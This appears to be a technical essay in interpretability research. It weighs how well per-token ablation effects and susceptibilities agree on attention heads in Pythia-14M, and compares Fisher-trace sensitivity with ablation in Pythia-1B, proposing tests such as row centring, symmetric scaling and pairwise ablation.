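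Both versions of the paper describe the correlation between per-token ablation effects and per-token susceptibilities as very small. This finding seems fairly robust to changes in how the susceptibilities were estimated, since the two versions have different estimates. In the check of averaged per-token susceptibilities against whole-dataset responses, the earlier version reports a correlation of 0.817 and a slope of 15.992, compared with 0.958 and 9.794 in the later version.

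Baker and colleagues also coloured a passage from FreeLaw, a dataset of court opinions, three times, by the susceptibilities of head 1:4, by its ablation deltas, and by the original loss. Repeated token pairs stand out in the first version because their susceptibilities are positive, but the other two show no visible pattern of repetition. Positive susceptibilities here are usually read to mean that head 1:4 suppresses repetitions, so removing it should make them easier to predict and give them negative deltas.

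This example is weaker evidence of a conflict than it looks, because the positive susceptibilities may mean only that these tokens depend on head 1:4 less than average. In that case, their ablation deltas would be near zero, like most of the deltas in the column, and no pattern would be visible.

The positive values also appear in heads other than 1:4. In patent text, repeated pairs have higher susceptibilities than tokens in general for all six layer-1 heads outside the induction circuit, and to a lesser extent for one of the two induction heads. Much of the pattern in the legal passage may therefore come from the response that all heads share. Colouring the passage again after row centring would show how much of the pattern is specific to head 1:4.

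The Pearson correlation can also be near zero when the two measures agree about which tokens a head matters most for. Suppose ablating a head adds 2 nats to the loss on 1% of tokens, and the loss changes on the other tokens scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. Even if the susceptibilities of that 1% were on average one standard deviation more negative than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.10 after reversing the sign of the susceptibilities. The overlap between the top-ranked tokens on each measure would probably show this agreement, but Baker and colleagues do not report that overlap.

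They also do not report rank correlations or an alignment of principal components, and the test leaves out 14 of the 16 heads. There is no null baseline, such as the correlation between head 0:0's deltas and another head's susceptibilities, to compare with the small correlation for head 0:0. There is also no noise ceiling, so noisy susceptibility estimates could also explain the low correlation.

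### Agreement about whole heads

The evidence for agreement comes from the principal components of the susceptibilities. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* (2024) had already mean-ablated every head of this model and classified the heads by function, based partly on ablation and partly on other measures, such as how strongly one head's output feeds into another. The second principal component of the susceptibilities matches part of this classification, because it separates the induction circuit from the other heads.

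The match holds in all four training runs, although different heads make up the circuit in each. In every run, the circuit includes a current-token head, which attends mostly from each token to itself.

| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads | Possible choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 | 1,568 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 | 224 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 | 224 |
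| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 | 1,568 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, counts the ways to choose the same number of heads from each layer. In run 1, for example, there are 56 ways to choose three of the eight heads in layer 0 and 28 ways to choose two of the eight in layer 1. If the head labels were random within each layer, an exact match in that run would have a probability of 1 in 1,568, so four matches are very unlikely to be due to chance.

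The signs are also what one would expect if ablating the induction heads makes repetitions harder to predict. Repeated pairs have negative scores on the second component, so the component makes the susceptibilities of the circuit's heads more negative on those tokens, which indicates expression.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the third component matches the ablation results less clearly than the induction circuit does. Closing brackets have clearly negative scores in both layers, and five heads have positive loadings. The 2024 study had used ablation to identify three of the five, 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, as heads that help match brackets. A fourth, 1:4, seemed to specialize in phrases that pair a verb with a particle, and in patterns such as the slashes in a web address. Baker and colleagues suggest that the slashes could count as a generalized kind of bracket, but a definition that loose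 could fit many heads.

A second analysis, in which Baker and colleagues examined the heads' responses to whole datasets over training, reproduced only part of the agreement. The second component explained 10.76% of the variance and separated head 0:1 from the six layer-1 heads outside the induction circuit. The third explained 1.63% and loaded strongly on both induction heads. The division within layer 1 was therefore similar to the one in the per-token analysis. But in layer 0, the third component loaded most strongly on heads 0:0, 0:2, 0:5 and 0:7, of which only 0:5 belongs to the circuit.

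### How both findings can hold

In the earlier version of their paper, Baker and colleagues argue that if ablations and susceptibilities are both valid ways to study a model's structure, they must often lead to the same conclusions. This doesn't require the individual measurements to correlate. A blood test and a scan can lead to the same diagnosis even if their numbers have no simple relation. But the analogy doesn't explain why the correlation was so low in this case.

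One reason may be the choice of heads. The direct test used heads 0:0 and 1:2, which are neither in the induction circuit nor among the three bracket heads in the main training run. It therefore leaves out the heads on which the two methods agree best. Testing head 1:6 or 1:7 on repeated pairs would be more informative.

The shared first component is probably a more important reason. It leaves only 4.66% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.86% in layer 1, so little of a typical head's column is specific to that head. Suppose a head's ablation deltas matched the remaining part of the column perfectly but were unrelated to the shared part. The correlation between the two columns would be the square root of the remaining share of the variance:

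√0.0466 ≈ 0.22 in layer 0, and √0.0086 ≈ 0.09 in layer 1.

The second and third components, which provide the evidence of agreement about heads, belong to this small remainder. The direct test used susceptibilities without row centring, so it mainly tested whether the ablation deltas follow the response that all heads share. They apparently do not for heads 0:0 and 1:2, since the tokens that respond most strongly to weight changes in any head are generally not the tokens whose predictions worsen most when one of these two heads is removed. Baker and colleagues could test the agreement specific to each head by centring the rows and recalculating the correlations from the same draws.

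The two comparisons also used different ablation evidence. The 2024 study relied on the tokens most harmed by mean ablation, while the direct test used zero ablation and included every token in the correlation. The most-harmed tokens can reveal a head's function even if the order of the other tokens is mostly noise, so this difference could explain part of the apparent conflict.

### The Pythia-14M clusters

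There is evidence from Pythia models that susceptibilities reflect some structure in the model, but it does not involve ablation. Gordon and colleagues grouped tokens by how Pythia-14M responds to weight changes, and they report that about half of the 510 resulting clusters match a sparse autoencoder feature from a different model, Pythia-70M. So tokens grouped using one network often activate the same feature in another, which makes it unlikely that the matched clusters are merely artefacts of the sampling procedure.

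But a match does not show that a particular head causes the model to predict the tokens in a cluster. An active feature shows that the network represents some property of the text, but later layers may not use it. The matching procedure also does not use the columns of the susceptibility matrix individually, so it cannot show whether the heads that respond to a cluster are the ones whose removal would worsen predictions of its tokens.

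The matches could also come from patterns in the training text that both networks learned. For example, one cluster contains the exponent 2 in expressions such as "a ** 2". Two networks that distinguish exponents from other numbers could group these tokens together while using different mechanisms.

The unmatched half is not strong evidence against the clusters either. An autoencoder can miss a pattern or split it among several features, and the larger model may represent it differently. The clustering algorithm can miss patterns too. Gordon and colleagues list a cluster for full stops that end mathematical statements but none for full stops that end ordinary sentences, although the ordinary ones form a recognizable region in their map of the susceptibilities.

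Some clusters, such as those for different parts of HTML markup, have many links to one another. Gordon and colleagues suggest that linked patterns in the text produce interacting structures in the model. Ablation could test this. If two linked clusters depend on the same mechanism, removing the heads that matter most for one should also harm the other, and harm it more than unlinked clusters with similar tokens and baseline losses.

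### Weight sensitivity and ablation in Pythia-1B

The largest related study compares ablation with a measure of sensitivity to weight changes other than susceptibility. Ji and colleagues asked whether the components of Pythia-1B that matter most for a task are also those whose weights the task constrains most. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings with four types of nested brackets.

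Pythia-1B learns this skill only partly, predicting 59.5% of the closing brackets correctly at the end of training. In 77% of its errors it predicts an opening bracket, which is usually also a legal continuation. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first at 86% of positions. Ji and colleagues used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit for the task. They then measured the weight sensitivity of all 144 components (128 heads and 16 feed-forward blocks) at each of the 154 checkpoints.

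Their main measure is the Fisher trace. Suppose random noise of relative size r displaces a component's weights. The average KL divergence between the original and the new predictions is

½ r² tr(F) + terms in r⁴ and higher powers,

where F, the Fisher matrix, contains the second derivatives of the divergence at the trained weights. The trace tr(F) adds up the curvature over all directions in which the component's weights can move. A component with a large trace is one whose weights cannot move far in a typical direction without changing the predictions.

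Ji and colleagues measured a component's causal effect as the divergence that removing it produces. The median partial rank correlation of 0.51 mentioned earlier is between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in this effect, and it mostly reflects a trend across the whole model.

Another of their measures is more specific to individual components. It is approximately a count of the constrained directions:

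½ Σ_i τr²μ_i / (1 + τr²μ_i),

where the μ_i are the eigenvalues of F, meaning the curvatures along its main directions, and τ sets how strongly the sampling distribution avoids changes in the predictions. A direction with τr²μ = 9 adds 0.45 to the total, close to the maximum of one half, while a direction with τr²μ = 0.1 adds only 0.05. Across the components as a whole, changes in this count followed changes in causal effect. But the count did not follow the growth of a circuit component that had already formed, so a component can apparently become more influential without a matching rise in the number of directions that the task constrains.

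None of these results compares the matrices A and X. The Fisher trace gives one number for each component and checkpoint, averaged over bracket strings, so it has no column of tokens to rank. It is also not a susceptibility, because it contains neither the excess loss on a token nor a covariance with the overall loss.

The closest quantity in a susceptibility calculation is the rise in overall loss, averaged over the draws for one head. If the trained weights are at a minimum and the displacements are small, this average also depends on the curvature summed over all directions. The study therefore suggests that a head's overall sensitivity to weight noise and its overall ablation effect tend to change together during training, but not that the two measurements would rank tokens alike. A similar test for the 24 heads of Pythia-14M would compare each head's average loss rise with its mean ablation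 delta.

### Telling the explanations apart

If a full comparison in Pythia also found little agreement after row centring, there would be at least four possible explanations. Sampling noise is the easiest to check. If the noise ceiling is only 0.10, an observed correlation of 0.05 could correspond to a true correlation of about 0.50, and the researcher needs more chains before drawing any conclusion. Noise cannot explain the mismatch if the ceiling is 0.60.

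The definitions could also cause a mismatch with no noise at all. In the one-weight example, the slope of the token's loss affects the ablation delta but not the susceptibility. The paired runs that measure this slope, which scale the head's output by 1 − t and 1 + t, can also remove it. If ℓ(s) is the token's loss when the head's output is multiplied by s, the symmetric effect is

c_t = ½ [ ℓ(1 − t) + ℓ(1 + t) ] − ℓ(1).

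The slope raises one of the two losses as much as it lowers the other, so it cancels, leaving only the curvature when t is small. If the susceptibilities agree with c_t much better than with the ordinary deltas, the slope causes the mismatch.

If the ablation effects and susceptibilities still differ, the covariance step may be the reason. The researcher can use the existing draws to calculate how much each token's loss rises on average when the head's weights vary. Like a susceptibility, this average covers all directions in weight space, but it doesn't involve covariance with the overall loss. If the average matches the ablation results and the susceptibility does not, the covariance causes the mismatch.

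A third possibility is that removing a head puts the later layers in a state they never encounter on real text. Comparing the symmetric effect at t = 0.1, 0.3 and 1 can test this too. At t = 1, one run removes the head's output and the other doubles it. If the effect agrees well with susceptibilities at t = 0.1 but no longer agrees at t = 1, the size of the intervention is the likely cause.

Ji and colleagues' results suggest that the directions in which the weights move may matter more than how far they move. The effect of slightly scaling a component's output almost perfectly tracked the effect of removing it, while the Fisher trace tracked the effect of removal much less closely. However, Ji and colleagues measured average changes in predictions on bracket strings, and the losses on individual tokens may behave differently.

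The susceptibilities may themselves come from weights that are too far from the trained ones. A larger localization strength γ keeps the sampled weights closer. But Ji and colleagues found that when γ was large enough to preserve Pythia-1B's predictions, the loss no longer had a noticeable influence on the draws, and the sampler produced little more than Gaussian noise. If agreement with ablation improved under those conditions, the susceptibilities might no longer have any advantage over the Gaussian baseline.

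Finally, other heads may compensate for the one removed, and the effect can be large. When Wang ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of two larger versions of GPT-2, the models lost only 4.7% and 3.6% of their gain from repetition. But compensation causes a mismatch only if removing a head triggers it more than small weight changes do. Otherwise, it would shrink the entries in both tables.

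To look for compensation, the researcher can ablate heads in pairs. If a_j and a_k are a token's deltas for two heads, and a_jk is its delta when both are removed, the interaction is

I_jk = a_jk − a_j − a_k.

A positive interaction means that removing both heads does more harm than the sum of their separate deltas, which happens when each head can partly replace the other. Pythia-14M has 276 pairs of heads, so testing every pair on 160 passages would take 44,160 forward passes. If compensation explains the mismatch, tokens with strongly negative susceptibilities but small deltas should have unusually large positive interactions.

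Some of this apparent compensation could be a side effect of unnatural internal states. Baker and colleagues cite other researchers' suggestion that "self-repair" may therefore be the wrong description. Repeating the pairwise test with resample ablation would help to tell the two explanations apart, because interactions that appear only under zero ablation are more likely to come from the unnatural input than from backup heads. Slightly changing the weights of two heads at once would be a further check. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that the curvature from changing two components together tracked the interaction between their ablations, so this kind of redundancy may be detectable without removing either head.
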